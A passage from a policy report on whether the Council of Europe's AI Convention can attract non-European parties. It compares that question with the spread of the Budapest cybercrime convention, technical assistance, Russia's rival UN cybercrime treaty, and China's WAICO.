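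Brazil joined the Budapest Convention without having helped to write it, so a treaty's European origin is not in itself an obstacle. But the Budapest Convention gave Brazilian police a way to obtain evidence from dozens of countries, and the AI Convention would give Brazil nothing comparable. Brazil is also large enough for its own AI rules to matter to foreign companies.

Brazil would also become a party about ten months after the deadline for adopting the rules of procedure, if the treaty takes effect in July 2027 and Brazil follows the moderate timetable set out earlier for Kenya. By then the EU may have 27 votes to Brazil's one.

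**India** faces the same disadvantages, and one vote for a country of more than 1.4 billion people would do little to address its complaint about treaties drafted without it. Its recent signing of the UN Cybercrime Convention suggests that it is more comfortable with treaties it had a chance to negotiate.

The exception for federal states would make joining easier for Brazil and India, but it could leave police use of facial recognition largely outside the treaty's reach. State governments run most of the police in both countries. If either country used the exception, the treaty would bind its central government, but in areas that belong to the states, the central government might only have to recommend the rules to them.

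The existing parties would gain more from Brazil or India joining than either country would, because having either as a member would make the treaty's claim to be global much more credible. That gives both governments some bargaining power. Before agreeing to apply, they could ask for a leading role in drafting the first protocol, or for a protocol on a subject that matters to them.

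## Can training and technical help bring countries in?

Training and legal advice probably helped willing governments join the Budapest Convention sooner, but there is little evidence that they won over unwilling ones. The Council of Europe runs an office in Romania for this work, with 47 staff at the end of 2025. The AI Convention has no equivalent office. It encourages parties to help other countries join, but creates no firm duty to do so and sets aside no money for it.

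### The office in Bucharest

The Council of Europe began helping governments apply the Budapest Convention in 2006. In 2013 it accepted Romania's offer to host a permanent office, and the Cybercrime Programme Office (C-PROC) opened in Bucharest in April 2014, according to the Council of Europe. Its staff help ministries draft cybercrime laws, train police, prosecutors and judges, and advise governments on setting up specialist units.

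The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the office had supported about 2,700 activities for some 140 countries by the end of 2025. That year, about 50 priority countries could get a broad range of support, while roughly 90 others took part in at least some events.

Two projects matter most outside Europe. Octopus pays for legal advice and training worldwide, and the committee that oversees the treaty relies on it for part of its work. GLACY, short for Global Action on Cybercrime, concentrates on a smaller group of countries. It began in 2013 with seven countries and €3.35 million for three years, according to *GLACY (Global Action Cybercrime)*, an entry in Cybil Portal, an online library of cyber assistance projects. Its successor, GLACY+, used the first group as regional hubs to share what they had learned with their neighbours and extended the work to Latin America and the Caribbean,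 according to the GFCE, a forum for organisations that provide such help. The current version is GLACY-e.

### Who pays for it

The office had seven projects under way in December 2025, with combined budgets of about €40.8 million:

| Project | Where it works | Budget (€ million) | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLACY-e | Africa, Asia, the Pacific and Latin America | 13.25 | EU |
| Octopus | Worldwide | 10.00 | Ten governments |
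| CyberSEE | South-East Europe and Türkiye | 5.55 | EU |
| CyberEast+ | Eastern Europe and the Caucasus | 3.89 | EU |
| CyberSouth+ | North Africa and the Middle East | 3.89 | EU |
| CyberSPEX | EU member states | 2.23 | EU |
| CyberUA | Ukraine | 2.00 | Voluntary contributions |

The Council of Europe adds 10% to the projects it shares with the EU, so the EU pays about €26 million, nearly two-thirds of the total. Annual spending is much lower because these budgets cover several years.

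This money is not secure. At the start of 2025, 37 of the office's 39 staff held posts that depended on projects with an end date, according to the Council of Europe (2025). That January the United States paused its funding for about six weeks. Octopus is due to run until the end of 2027, but the Council of Europe has not yet secured funding for it beyond 2026. The combined budget of the office's projects was over €49 million in 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *C-PROC activity report for 2023*, and had fallen to just over €34 million a year later.

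### From a draft law to membership

Seychelles received help before it was invited to join, and it joined 15 months after the invitation. It had taken part in the office's training and other activities, according to CADE's *Seychelles invited to join Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a notice from a civil society project on digital policy. Octopus had also supported reform of its cybercrime law. The invitation allowed further help under Octopus and GLACY-e. It also made Seychelles an observer on the Cybercrime Convention Committee, so its officials could follow the parties' discussions before the country joined.

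Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda have been invited to join but have not yet done so. Both projects supported legal reform in Malaysia, and Octopus trained investigators and prosecutors in Antigua and Barbuda. The Council of Europe attributed the invitations partly to its assistance and said they would "permit more support".

The rules on who gets help give governments a reason to apply. The office will advise on legislation in countries without an invitation, such as Uganda and Zambia, but it gives priority to parties and invited states for other kinds of help. Kenya and Malawi, for example, joined the GLACY-e project in 2025, after receiving their invitations.

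However, this reward comes with the invitation to join, so a government can get much of it without ever joining. Kenya gets the training and sits in the committee as an observer while its accession is pending. To encourage invited countries to join sooner, the Council of Europe could reserve some of its help for parties, but it would then have less to offer the countries that most need help to join.

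### Does the help make countries join?

It is hard to tell whether training and technical help bring countries in, because governments that already plan to join are the most likely to ask for help. Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty and four have decided to join. If only those four ask for help with their laws, and only those four join, the help will look completely effective even if it changed nothing.

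Three of the older projects show how much the choice of countries matters. The lists for the second and third come from the Council of Europe (2023), which published an evaluation of its cybercrime work:

| Project | Countries | Parties by October 2026 | Not parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLACY (2013–2016) | 7 | 6 | South Africa |
| GLACY+ (began in 2016) | 17 | 16 | Burkina Faso |
| Cybercrime@South (active in 2018–2021) | 5 | 2 | Algeria, Jordan, Lebanon |

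The GLACY results look excellent, but some of the countries had already joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Mauritius joined in the year the first project began, and three of the 17 countries in GLACY+ were parties by the end of 2015. South Africa signed the convention early and received similar training, but it still has not ratified.

The current project, GLACY-e, explicitly selects countries that are already parties or that have asked to join and received an invitation, according to Cybil Portal's *Global Action on Cybercrime Enhanced (GLACY-e)*. A high rate of accession among them would therefore be weak evidence that the project works.

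Cybercrime@South is a somewhat better test, because its members shared a region rather than a plan to join. Morocco and Tunisia became parties. Algeria, Jordan and Lebanon did not, and none has an invitation to join, although the successor project still works with them. Five countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and Morocco was also in the GLACY projects. Still, two out of five is probably closer to what assistance achieves among undecided governments.

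The 2023 evaluation is the most thorough outside study of this work. Bridges Consulting, a private firm, carried it out for the Council of Europe's internal oversight body. The evaluation covered 2018 to 2021 and looked at 41 countries, 37 of which had reportedly changed their laws to match the treaty. The evaluators then checked each country's preceding three years for ten conditions, such as a Council of Europe project, press coverage of cybercrime or pressure from the EU.

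They concluded that the projects were very relevant to legal reform but not sufficient for it. Reform was most likely to follow when the press was also covering cybercrime and the government had already made it a policy goal. Some countries changed their laws without any project at all.

This result concerns new laws, not accession, and the evaluators relied largely on what officials and other participants told them. They also had no real comparison group, because all 41 countries were either parties or observers. The study left out uninterested governments, so it can't show whether help makes such governments interested.

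The evaluators gave lobbying most of the credit for countries joining. Senior staff met governments around the world, existing parties encouraged their neighbours, and the projects then helped with the legal work. The number of parties rose by 16% over the four years. The study had no comparison group, so it can't support the evaluators' claim of "unequivocal evidence" of success.

The office's own claims also call for some caution. In its report for 2025, it stated that its support had preceded that year's accessions. But one of the four new parties was New Zealand, which has plenty of its own legal drafters and is not among the countries the report describes as assisted. The office also attributed the growing interest since 2022 to the Second Protocol and the new UN treaty.

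The help probably still matters, because applicants normally need a draft law and a small justice ministry may have nobody who has ever written rules on electronic evidence. An outside expert can fill that gap in a few months. The effect is probably largest in countries such as Vanuatu or São Tomé and Príncipe, which were both in GLACY-e when they joined in 2025, and close to zero in countries that can draft the law themselves.

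### Whose law, and who enforces it?

Such assistance is open to the criticism that donors use it to export their own law. The EU pays for most of the office's work, and several projects are organised around the regions used in EU foreign policy. The 2023 evaluation found a similar pattern in the Council of Europe's work on human trafficking, where the EU, as main donor, largely determined which countries received help and for what.

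One reply is that governments choose whether to take part and whether to pass the laws. Some of the teaching also comes through hubs in countries such as Ghana and Sri Lanka. The Council of Europe (2026) stated that the office works to ensure that cybercrime laws do not restrict free expression more than necessary. But digital rights groups told the evaluators that nobody had listened to them while the Second Protocol was being written, and the evaluators recommended a regular forum for them.

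The criticism could apply more strongly to AI. The AI Convention contains so little wording to copy that an EU-paid adviser helping Tarvia write an AI law would probably start from the AI Act.

A more serious worry is that countries pass laws but do not enforce them. The evaluators linked the nine cybercrime projects of 2018–2021, which had a total budget of €50.6 million, to 30 changes in legislation, four in policy and only one in the working practices of police, courts or other bodies. About 95% of UN members had reformed their cybercrime laws or were doing so by 2024, but many of the reforms were also incomplete, particularly on investigative powers, according to Cybil Portal's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2025).

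The count of one probably understates what the projects achieved. Six of the nine were still running, and the evaluators separately recorded 13 cases in which a project had strengthened an institution, along with two early changes in practice. Since then the office has put more effort into lasting skills, for example by building cybercrime courses into Colombia's judicial academies. In 2025, GLACY-e supported a police operation in Asia whose results would have been hard to achieve with a new law alone. Investigators examined more than 33,000 images and videos of child abuse and prioritised cases involving 136 children and 70 suspects.

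By contrast, the Council of Europe's treaty on human trafficking relies on independent experts who visit each party, publish a report and return some years later. According to the same evaluation, this monitoring contributed to 76 changes in practice, 46 in legislation and 38 in policy from late 2016 to 2021. The figures are not strictly comparable, because governments reported many of the changes themselves and the experts ask directly for changes in practice. But the AI Convention resembles the trafficking treaty more than the cybercrime one, because it is mainly about protecting people. Its parties may therefore gain more from rigorous reviews than from training courses.

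### What Article 25 asks of parties

The AI Convention deals with assistance to outside states in one sentence of Article 25. Parties "shall" cooperate with each other, but they are only "encouraged", "as appropriate", to help outside states act consistently with the treaty and join it. A party that never helped an outside state would not be in breach. The sentence also applies only to parties, so it has no legal effect until the treaty enters into force.

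The treaty does not create an assistance fund, and the contributions of non-European parties pay only for the Conference's own activities. The Conference may propose ways to bring in outside expertise, and a party such as Japan could pay for training in Asia. The Budapest Convention spread through voluntary funding, so the AI Convention could too, despite its weak wording on assistance. But it still lacks a committed donor and an office to spend the money.

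GLACY gives a rough idea of the cost. Its first phase cost about €480,000 per country over three years. At that rate, a similar AI project for 20 countries would cost nearly €10 million, before inflation. It might well cost more, because cybercrime training is mostly for police, prosecutors and judges, while an AI project would also have to reach welfare offices, hospitals, schools and regulators.

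### HUDERIA and other AI tools

The most concrete thing the Council of Europe could teach is HUDERIA, its method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee that drafted the AI Convention adopted it in November 2024. HUDERIA is guidance, so parties may use it, adapt it or choose another method to meet their duty to manage risks.

HUDERIA has four main parts. If Tarvia's welfare office applied them to its software for refusing benefit claims, it would:

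1. **Analyse the context.** Officials describe what the software does, where it will operate and what could go wrong, and ask whether AI is a suitable solution at all.
2. **Consult the people affected.** They identify claimants and others with a stake in the decision, and find out what worries them.
3. **Assess the impact.** They judge how serious each possible harm is, how many people it could reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
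4. **Plan the response.** They decide how to prevent or reduce each harm and how claimants can obtain a remedy.

The office would repeat the exercise when the software or its use changed. A course could teach a ministry this method more easily than it could teach a general duty to "adopt or maintain" measures. But HUDERIA takes skilled staff and time, and a government that cannot spare them could easily turn it into a form that officials fill in after buying the system.

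Other work on AI is small or has a different purpose. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) announces a tool for detecting algorithmic discrimination and finding redress. The announcement is filed under Belgium, Finland and Portugal, all EU members. The Bucharest office also covers AI, but mainly how criminals use it and how it can help investigators. For instance, the office held workshops in Chile on AI and cybercrime.

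The office could do more. One of its priorities for 2026 and beyond is to help other Council of Europe standards, including those on AI, reach countries outside Europe. It has contacts in about 140 countries, a network that would take a new AI office years to build. But most of these contacts are in justice ministries and police forces, which may not take the lead on AI.

Help with drafting laws would also do little for the treaty right now. The non-European countries that can already sign but have not, such as Australia and Mexico, can write their own laws. Those that might need help, such as Benin or Fiji, cannot join until the treaty is in force.

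### The agreement with Microsoft

In October 2026 the Council of Europe signed an agreement with Microsoft to cooperate on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). The agreement, signed in Strasbourg, covers AI and responsible technological development, according to Daws (2026) in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*.

Microsoft has expertise that a small ministry lacks, and the Council of Europe has little money of its own for training. But Microsoft also sells AI systems to governments and businesses, and the AI Convention requires governments to address the risks of such systems. Suppose Tarvia's oversight body learned to test software in a course that Microsoft had paid for, using Microsoft's tools. It might later have to decide whether a Microsoft product discriminated against welfare claimants. Even if its staff were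 impartial, the claimants would have reason to doubt the decision.

The Council of Europe has taken company money before. Private donors helped pay for some of its cybercrime projects between 2006 and 2014, including the first international conferences, which the 2023 evaluators considered essential to the organisation's standing in the field. Staff put each contribution through a five-step check. The evaluators judged that this protected the organisation from undue pressure, but that parts of it took too much work for the small sums involved.

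That record is only partly reassuring. On cybercrime, technology companies and governments mostly want the same thing, since hackers target both. Under the AI Convention, governments are supposed to control those companies, among others. A sensible minimum would be to publish what Microsoft contributes in money, staff and software, and to give it no say over which countries receive help or what regulators learn about its products.

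### Help from the UN, China, the EU and development banks

Governments that want help with AI can get it from outside the Council of Europe. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, helps countries assess their laws, institutions and skills against its non-binding 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. In 2024, China announced a plan to train officials and experts from developing countries, as part of a wider diplomatic effort. The EU helps candidate countries prepare for EU law, which now includes the AI Act.

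Development banks work on a much larger scale: a single World Bank loan for digital infrastructure or public services can exceed the combined budget of all seven projects in Bucharest. Such loans can pay for networks, data centres and equipment, which many governments want more than advice on legal safeguards. The comparison is slightly unfair, since countries must repay loans and legal advice costs little to provide. But a minister with few staff will probably prioritise the programme that brings more money.

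Until the AI Convention is in force, donors cannot make training or technical help conditional on being a party to it. They could at most ask for a signature, which most developing countries cannot yet give. China has no obvious reason to promote the treaty through its aid.

The EU is the donor most likely to link training to joining the treaty. It already finances GLACY-e, where an invitation to join the Budapest Convention helps a country qualify for training, and it could fund an AI project on the same terms once the treaty takes effect. That would give countries such as Kenya a practical reason to apply, although, as with cybercrime, they might take the training and put off joining.

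## What happened when Russia promoted a rival cybercrime treaty?

Russia obtained a UN treaty on cybercrime, but members of the Budapest Convention made sure it largely copied their rules. The Budapest Convention also gained parties during the talks, possibly because the rival treaty prompted governments to choose between the two. The UN Cybercrime Convention has 96 signatures, including China's and India's, but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs.

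### Russia's objection and early drafts

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention, but from 2004 its foreign ministry campaigned against the treaty. The ministry objected to Article 32, the rule on police access to data stored abroad. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the committee that oversees the treaty, wrote in Just Security that G8 ministers had agreed on this rule in Moscow in 1999. In his view, Russia had little interest in cooperating against cybercrime and wanted governments to control what their citizens could read.

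Seger worked for the Council of Europe, so he is not neutral, but Russia's own proposals support much of his account. In 2009 Russia joined an agreement with China and four Central Asian states that classed information as a threat if it distorted people's view of the political system. Two years later Russia's foreign ministry published a plan for a convention that also covered the "unauthorized dissemination of information".

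Russia lobbied unsuccessfully for a UN cybercrime treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010. As a compromise, the UN set up an expert group, which met seven times by 2021 but never agreed on whether the world needed such a treaty. Meanwhile, in July 2016, Russia presented its own draft to the heads of foreign security and intelligence agencies at a forum in St Petersburg, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’* (2026). It sent a version to the UN in October 2017.

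The 2016 draft had "cybercrime" in its title, but Russia later insisted on the much broader phrase "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes". The word "cybercrime" suggests hacking and fraud, while the longer phrase could cover anything a government bans online, including a critical post on social media.

### The complaint about a European treaty

To get its treaty, Russia needed votes from governments that did not share its views on controlling information. Together with China, it argued that the Budapest Convention served Western interests. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, reports that this argument appealed to many nonaligned countries. In *From Budapest to Hanoi*, Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) cite the complaint that the Budapest Convention was "in name and spirit a European convention", and add that some former colonies thought it paid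 too little attention to sovereignty.

The complaint was partly true, since most parties outside Europe had accepted a text that others wrote. India and Brazil both objected on this ground. According to EU Cyber Direct, Brazil called the treaty biased towards the West and supported Russia's calls for a replacement at meetings of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. South Africa had helped draft the Budapest Convention, but it too raised concerns about sovereignty.

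In 2019, Russia and 17 co-sponsors proposed a UN General Assembly resolution to set up a committee to write a new cybercrime treaty. The Assembly adopted it on 27 December by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the EU. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) shows that the resolution's supporters were not always hostile to the existing treaty, the Budapest Convention. Armenia, already a party to the convention, voted in favour, as did Antigua and Barbuda, which has since been invited to join it.

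### How the Budapest parties shaped the text

After the resolution passed, its opponents tried to influence the treaty. Australia, for example, had voted against the talks but then argued that the new treaty should "draw heavily" on existing ones, especially the Budapest Convention, according to EU Cyber Direct.

States seeking to change Russia's proposed rules for the treaty talks had an early success in May 2021, when the General Assembly adopted a Brazilian amendment by 88 votes to 42 and a British one by 82 to 33, the United Nations reported.

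Negotiations ran from February 2022 to August 2024, starting just after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States and Europe had opposed the Algerian chair, but Propp and Kennedy-Mayo judge that the chair proved fair-minded. Russia's draft included offences such as "incitement to subversive activity" and extremism, which many governments found vague and threatening.

At the final session, Iran forced seven votes in an attempt to defeat human rights safeguards. Russia supported the attempt, but only about twenty countries voted against the safeguards each time. The votes suggest that many of the 79 governments that backed the 2019 resolution wanted a UN treaty but not Russia's version of it. They don't measure how Russia's support changed, because they concerned different questions from the resolution.

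The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024. Russia got a UN treaty and kept its preferred phrase in the long title, but the treaty did not include the offences it wanted on extremism and subversion or make the Budapest Convention obsolete. In return for leaving out the disputed offences, the negotiators agreed to hold later talks on a protocol that could add more crimes.

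### How the two treaties compare

The Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024) describes most of the shared offences and investigative powers as "more or less identical". The main similarities and differences are:

| Subject | Budapest Convention | UN Cybercrime Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Shared offences | Hacking, interception, interference with data and systems, misuse of devices, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material | Much the same |
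| Other offences | Copyright infringement | Grooming children, sharing intimate images without consent, money laundering |
| Evidence powers | Preserve, demand, search for and seize data; intercept communications | The same, plus freezing and confiscating criminal proceeds |
| Help to other countries | Electronic evidence of any offence | Electronic evidence of the treaty's own offences and of crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
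| Safeguards | Domestic law must give "adequate protection" to human rights; the text names specific human rights treaties | Domestic law must protect rights in line with the state's international obligations; the text names no treaties |
| Grounds for refusing help | Include political persecution | Include essential national interests, discrimination and data protection law |

The UN treaty defines some offences more loosely than the Budapest Convention does. Computer fraud under the Budapest Convention must cause a loss of property, while the UN version can also cover deception that makes someone do something they otherwise wouldn't. The Council of Europe says the UN rules on the liability of companies and accomplices also set lower standards of intent.

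The UN safeguards are stronger in some respects. They add a right to an effective remedy and explicitly apply when a state helps a foreign investigation. Article 6 also bars anyone from interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of free expression, a rule that no earlier UN crime treaty contained.

Suppose a foreign government charges a journalist living in Tarvia with extremism, which carries a five-year sentence under its own law. Neither treaty requires states to criminalise extremism, but that government could use either to ask Tarvia for the journalist's emails. The Budapest Convention covers evidence of any offence, and a five-year sentence meets the UN treaty's threshold. Tarvia could refuse if it had good reason to think the aim was to punish the journalist for their political opinions.

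The two treaties differ more in who could send such a request. Any UN member can join the UN treaty, but the Budapest parties must agree unanimously to admit most newcomers. That requirement gives the journalist only limited protection, since the Budapest parties have admitted governments that tolerate little opposition.

### Objections and replies

Human rights groups, technology companies and the UN's own human rights office objected that the treaty gives police strong powers but lets each government decide how to apply the safeguards. Security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws before criminals do, wanted an exemption from the hacking offences, but the treaty only mentions their work approvingly in an article on prevention. Microsoft warned that governments could force travelling staff to reveal secrets by using a power to make people who know a computer system help search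 it.

Defenders reply that police have used nearly the same powers under the Budapest Convention for two decades. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo add that the new treaty has more safeguards than the UN treaties on organised crime and corruption, and is the first legal assistance treaty to let states refuse requests on grounds of discrimination.

The comparison with the Budapest Convention won't satisfy every critic, because some also object to that treaty. The free expression group ARTICLE 19 found in its briefing *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) that it "fails to strike a proper balance". Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) sharply attacked the UN treaty but credited democratic governments with removing problematic crimes from the text.

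The defenders are probably right about the wording, but the critics have the better argument about enforcement. Safeguards help only if the governments answering requests apply them. The Council of Europe's *Update on the United Nations treaty process* (2024) said the treaty's Conference of the States Parties was unlikely to review whether governments apply them.

### The UN treaty in December 2026

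The UN treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 states signed at the ceremony, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatures and three ratifications, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

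The UN treaties on organised crime and corruption each took effect within three years of adoption, and both now have more than 190 parties. To take effect as quickly, the UN cybercrime treaty would need 37 more ratifications by about September 2027, which looks very unlikely. Even so, the membership of the first two treaties shows how widely a UN treaty can eventually spread. The Budapest Convention has less than half as many parties after 25 years.

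Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam have ratified the treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they conflict with Islamic law, its legislation and its social values. The Council of Europe had praised the articles on grooming and intimate images as useful additions to its own treaty. Russia, which wanted the treaty most, has not ratified it. Its government planned to submit it to parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026, according to Meduza.

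The United States has not signed. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo concluded that the treaty would be far less effective without access to the data that American companies hold.

The signatories have also failed to agree on how the Conference will work. Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, described a deadlock in Vienna in January 2026 over whether outside groups could take part in the Conference's meetings. Russia and the African Group wanted tight limits, while the EU, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted open participation. The committee will meet again in January 2027.

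### The planned protocol

The January meeting may also begin talks on the protocol promised in 2024. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder, historical content and the criminal use of AI. The draft would also let governments criminalise other intentional unlawful acts online that cause substantial harm. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI, and to hold advertising, technical and payment companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services.

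Russia presents its proposals as protection for young people. Grigory Lukyantsev, a foreign ministry official, said the protocol would cover dangerous crimes that young people are increasingly drawn into through the internet, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a report from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

The United States called the talks premature because no government has yet tested the main treaty, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Britain wants proof of a gap that neither the treaty nor other international agreements fill. The EU, Norway and New Zealand are similarly cautious. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support talks but want a limited scope.

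If governments cannot reach consensus, a protocol will need a two-thirds majority of the treaty's parties. Russia is therefore unlikely to get its full list while most democracies take part. But only parties can vote, so democracies that sign but delay ratification could leave the decision to others.

### Did the rival help the Budapest Convention?

The Budapest Convention had 66 parties when UN talks on the rival treaty began in February 2022, 76 when they ended in August 2024 and 84 by October 2026. All 18 new parties came from outside the Council of Europe. The rival treaty did not stop this growth, but it is harder to say whether it contributed.

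New invitations are a better guide than accession dates, because countries often take years to join after they apply. Invitations were much more frequent during the UN talks than afterwards, and only six countries received one in the 31 months after March 2024.

**The rival prompted governments to choose.** This explanation fits the invitations well. For more than two years, officials from around the world debated a text based on the Budapest Convention, and many must have learned that their countries could already join the original. The Council of Europe credited the talks with "considerable additional interest" in its treaty. In December 2024 it suggested that more countries might apply, partly because nobody could now accuse the Budapest Convention of blocking a UN treaty. Only three new countries received invitations over the next 22 months, so any boost seems to have faded once the talks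 ended.

**Assistance increased.** Training and legal advice certainly helped some of the newcomers, but the Bucharest office was already working during the lull in accessions before late 2023, so assistance alone doesn't explain the timing well. The office's project budgets were higher in 2023 than in 2024, which fits the timing somewhat better. But donors may have paid for more help because of the UN talks, in which case both the rival treaty and the assistance contributed.

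**The trends were unrelated.** The Second Protocol opened for signature three months after the UN talks began and gave governments a separate reason to join. Domestic events also mattered, as in Papua New Guinea, which applied after a riot. Vanuatu applied before the UN talks had started. The pandemic may also have delayed some decisions until the years of the talks.

The rival UN treaty probably led some countries to apply to join the Budapest Convention sooner, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of the Second Protocol. They also provide little evidence that the UN treaty drew countries away from Budapest. The most likely exception is Burkina Faso, which let its Budapest invitation lapse in December 2024 and signed the UN treaty ten months later.

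### Countries in both treaties

Just over half of the Budapest parties have signed the UN treaty as well. Records in the Dutch Treaty Database identify 95 of the 96 signatories, counting those up to 29 September 2026:

| Position on the Budapest Convention | Signed the UN treaty | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Party, Council of Europe member (45) | 23 | France, Germany, Norway, United Kingdom |
| Party, other state (39) | 21 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Nigeria, Philippines |
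| Signed but not ratified (2) | 2 | Ireland, South Africa |
| Invited to join (11) | 4 | Malaysia, Mozambique, Timor-Leste, Uruguay |
| None of these | 45 | China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Russia, the EU |

Governments evidently treat the UN treaty and the Budapest Convention as compatible. Kazakhstan and Papua New Guinea both signed the UN treaty and later joined the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty gives existing parties to the convention a way to work with countries that will never join it. Azerbaijan is the only state that has ratified both.

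The two treaties share many rules, so China's signature, like India's, suggests that who wrote the text mattered at least as much as its content.

### What carries over to AI

The complaint about European authorship would also apply to the AI Convention. If a rival treaty appeared, the convention's supporters could join the talks and try to put their own rules into the new text, as the Budapest parties did. They would already have some allies among the governments that negotiated the convention.

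The AI Convention would give them less to work with, however. When the UN talks began, the Budapest Convention had been in force for more than 17 years, and police in dozens of countries were using it. The AI Convention is not in force, and its duties are general, so negotiators would have fewer precise rules to copy. It also has nothing like the Budapest Convention's Second Protocol, which offers tools the UN treaty lacks and so still gives countries a reason to join the Budapest Convention.

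Undecided governments also lose little by waiting to see what alternatives to the AI Convention appear. In cybercrime, a prosecutor who needs evidence from abroad cannot put a case on hold until a UN treaty takes effect, so a treaty already in force is immediately useful. A rival treaty could therefore slow the AI Convention even though the UN talks did not slow the Budapest Convention.

The proposed UN protocol may become a rival to the AI Convention on part of its subject. Anjum and Abdalla note that the UN treaty already covers crimes committed with AI if they meet its definitions, so a scammer who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails is still committing fraud. China's proposal on false information would go further and give governments a new basis for prosecuting speech. Signatories of the AI Convention have declared that they oppose using AI for arbitrary censorship. Five of them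 (Albania, Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and Uruguay), along with San Marino and the EU, have also signed the UN treaty, so they will have to defend that position in Vienna.

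## Which rival AI projects could draw countries away?

China's new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the AI Convention's most serious rival in attracting developing countries. It offers training and technology, accepts any state and had 38 members within about a month of its launch. But countries can join both, and Georgia has signed up to each. No rival project has produced binding rules on how governments use AI. Neglect is probably a greater danger to the Convention. The EU, Canada and Norway, which all signed it, are now calling for new global arrangements for the most capable models, and President Trump's administration rejects international AI rules altogether.

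### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, and neither can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference for governments. Its opening session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and campaign groups (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

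The panel presented its first report there. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

The panel complements the AI Convention. A party deciding under Article 16 whether to ban some use of AI could rely on the panel's findings, and so could a government that never joins the convention.

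The Dialogue could help the treaty spread by giving its supporters a place to meet governments that had no part in the drafting. It could also hinder the treaty by giving those governments a respectable reason to wait, since they can say they prefer the UN. They may wait a long time, because the Dialogue has no mandate to draft a treaty or to meet again after its next session, in New York in May 2027. The UN spent a decade discussing cybercrime in an expert group before treaty talks began.

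The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before Geneva, and governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for the AI Convention, which contains far more on safeguards than on help for poorer countries. Its priorities are therefore closer to those of campaigners than to those of the governments that would have to join.

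### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is not part of the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

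WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists WAICO's three priorities as building members' AI skills, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Remedies for people whom AI has harmed, which are central to the AI Convention, are not among the priorities.

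Eight more countries signed within weeks: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* gives a total of 38. The table uses SESEC's list of 37, which counts Russia as Asian:

| Region | WAICO members | AI Convention signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | 0 |
| Asia | 16 | 2 |
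| Americas | 5 | 3 |
| Europe | 3 | 16, including the EU |

A Chinese state body estimated that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and people. The population estimate looks high, since the members have roughly 40% of the world's people, more than two-fifths of them in China. Even so, the AI Convention's signatories have only about one in seven of the world's people, counting all 27 EU countries.

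WAICO's main attraction is practical help. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to WAICO members other than China, each country would get about 27 a year. That is a modest number, but enough for a small ministry to notice. The AI Convention has no training programme for non-members.

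WAICO is also much easier to join. Any state can become a member. The ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania simply signed the agreement in Beijing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Kenya was a founding member of WAICO but still cannot join the AI Convention.

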